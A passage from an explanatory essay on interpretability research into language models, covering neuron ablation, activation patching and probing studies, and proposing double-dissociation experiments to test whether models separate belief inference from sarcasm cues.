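If a neuron has an activation of 0.8 when Ali wins and 0.2 when he loses, and the sensitivity is 0.5, its score is 0.3. A neuron with an activation of 5 in both versions scores zero because its activation doesn't change.

Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, gave them the activations they would have had in the alternative version, and measured the effect on the other tasks:

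| Neurons altered | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same type | Fall in accuracy on other types of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much better evidence for separate systems than the earlier studies found, and the pattern was similar in all six models. Vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain it, since the much weaker GPT-2 separated language from the other tasks but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. But the effect was smallest for social reasoning, whose nine tasks cover emotions, goals, relationships and moral norms as well as beliefs. Neurons that matter for naming Ali's feelings therefore count as social even if they don't matter for working out what he knows.

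The two approaches also gave different results for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't do any task that uses words, whereas Han and colleagues' models made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. The difference probably has more to do with which units Han and colleagues chose, and how few, than with how the researchers switched units off. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that setting units to zero can disrupt a model even if those units are irrelevant to the task, because their activation is rarely exactly zero. Swapping in activations from another example avoids this problem, but Han and colleagues got similar results when they used zeros.

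Hanna and colleagues got mixed results when they looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks, meaning the smallest part of a model that can do the task when the researchers disable everything else. Circuits for grammar and word meaning shared few components with one another or with circuits for tasks such as reasoning. But the grammar circuits did each other's tasks better than they did the reasoning tasks. Whether a model seems to have a separate language system therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

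### From false beliefs to sarcasm

None of these ablation studies tested sarcasm. AlKhamissi and Jamaa used questions about where characters would look for things, and Han and colleagues' social tasks did not include sarcasm.

The three stories would suit Han and colleagues' method well, because they come in pairs that differ in one detail. Comparing the mistake with the lie would pick out neurons that respond to what the speaker knows. Comparing the lie with the sarcasm would pick out neurons that respond to what she thinks her friend knows. If researchers then replaced this second group's activations on the sarcasm story with those from the lie, the model should answer "lying", but still answer correctly that it was raining and that the woman had seen the rain.

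Researchers can also look inside the model for information about characters' beliefs. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues reported in a 2023 study, cited by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, that models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. Researchers usually find such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. They could train a probe on stories without irony to detect whether one character thinks another has seen something. If the probe also worked on the weather stories, the model would at least contain the information it needs to tell sarcasm from a lie.

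Finding this information with a probe wouldn't show that the model uses it. The speech models in the previous section carried information about tone of voice that hardly affected their answers. Researchers would also have to change what the probe reads, from "she thinks he knows" to "she thinks he doesn't", and see whether the label changes from "sarcastic" to "lying".

### What would count as a double dissociation

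Researchers could more usefully look for a double dissociation between inferring intentions and matching cues than for one between literal language and sarcasm, which is as unlikely in a model as in a patient.

Researchers could first find belief-tracking units using false-belief stories that contain no irony. If a model needs these units only for second-order inference, switching them off should lower its average score on the three stories from 1 to about 2/3, and all the new errors should be on lies and sarcasm. The model should still recognise the mistakes, answer the factual questions, and detect sarcasm in stock phrases such as "oh, great". A fall to 1/3 would mean it had also lost first-order inference or could no longer follow the stories.

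Removing units that respond to typical sarcastic wording should have the reverse effect. The model should do badly on stock phrases without a story around them but still get the three stories right. In both cases, removing the selected units would have to do more damage than removing random sets of the same size, and researchers would have to test the model on stories they hadn't used to select the units.

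Each lesion must also be selective on its own. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 17 models. In all of them, switching off neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English, but in 12, switching off neurons selected for English had no reliably selective effect. The sum of the two effects was still reliably positive in every model, because a large effect for Chinese can make the sum positive even when there is no selective effect for English. If a study of sarcasm reported only such a sum, readers could mistake a single dissociation for a double one.

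If an experiment found both patterns, the model would depend on different units for the two tasks, but, as with Plaut's network, the labels given to those units could still be wrong. Units that seem to represent what the speaker thinks her friend knows might only track who was in which room. To rule this out, researchers could add stories in which the model has to remember people's movements but nobody is wrong about anything.

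It would also remain unclear whether the model infers beliefs the way people do. Psychologists disagree about whether people reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go more directly from what they see to a judgement. A lesion that stops a model from distinguishing lies from sarcasm is compatible with any of the three.

The experiment also would not show that the model infers intent without being asked. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that models often need a prompt before they reason about other minds, whereas people find it hard to stop. A question that offers "mistaken", "lying" and "sarcastic" as answers directs the model's attention to the speaker. A user who sarcastically types "Wonderful, the backup worked perfectly" gives no such hint, so a model that had passed every test here might still take the message literally.
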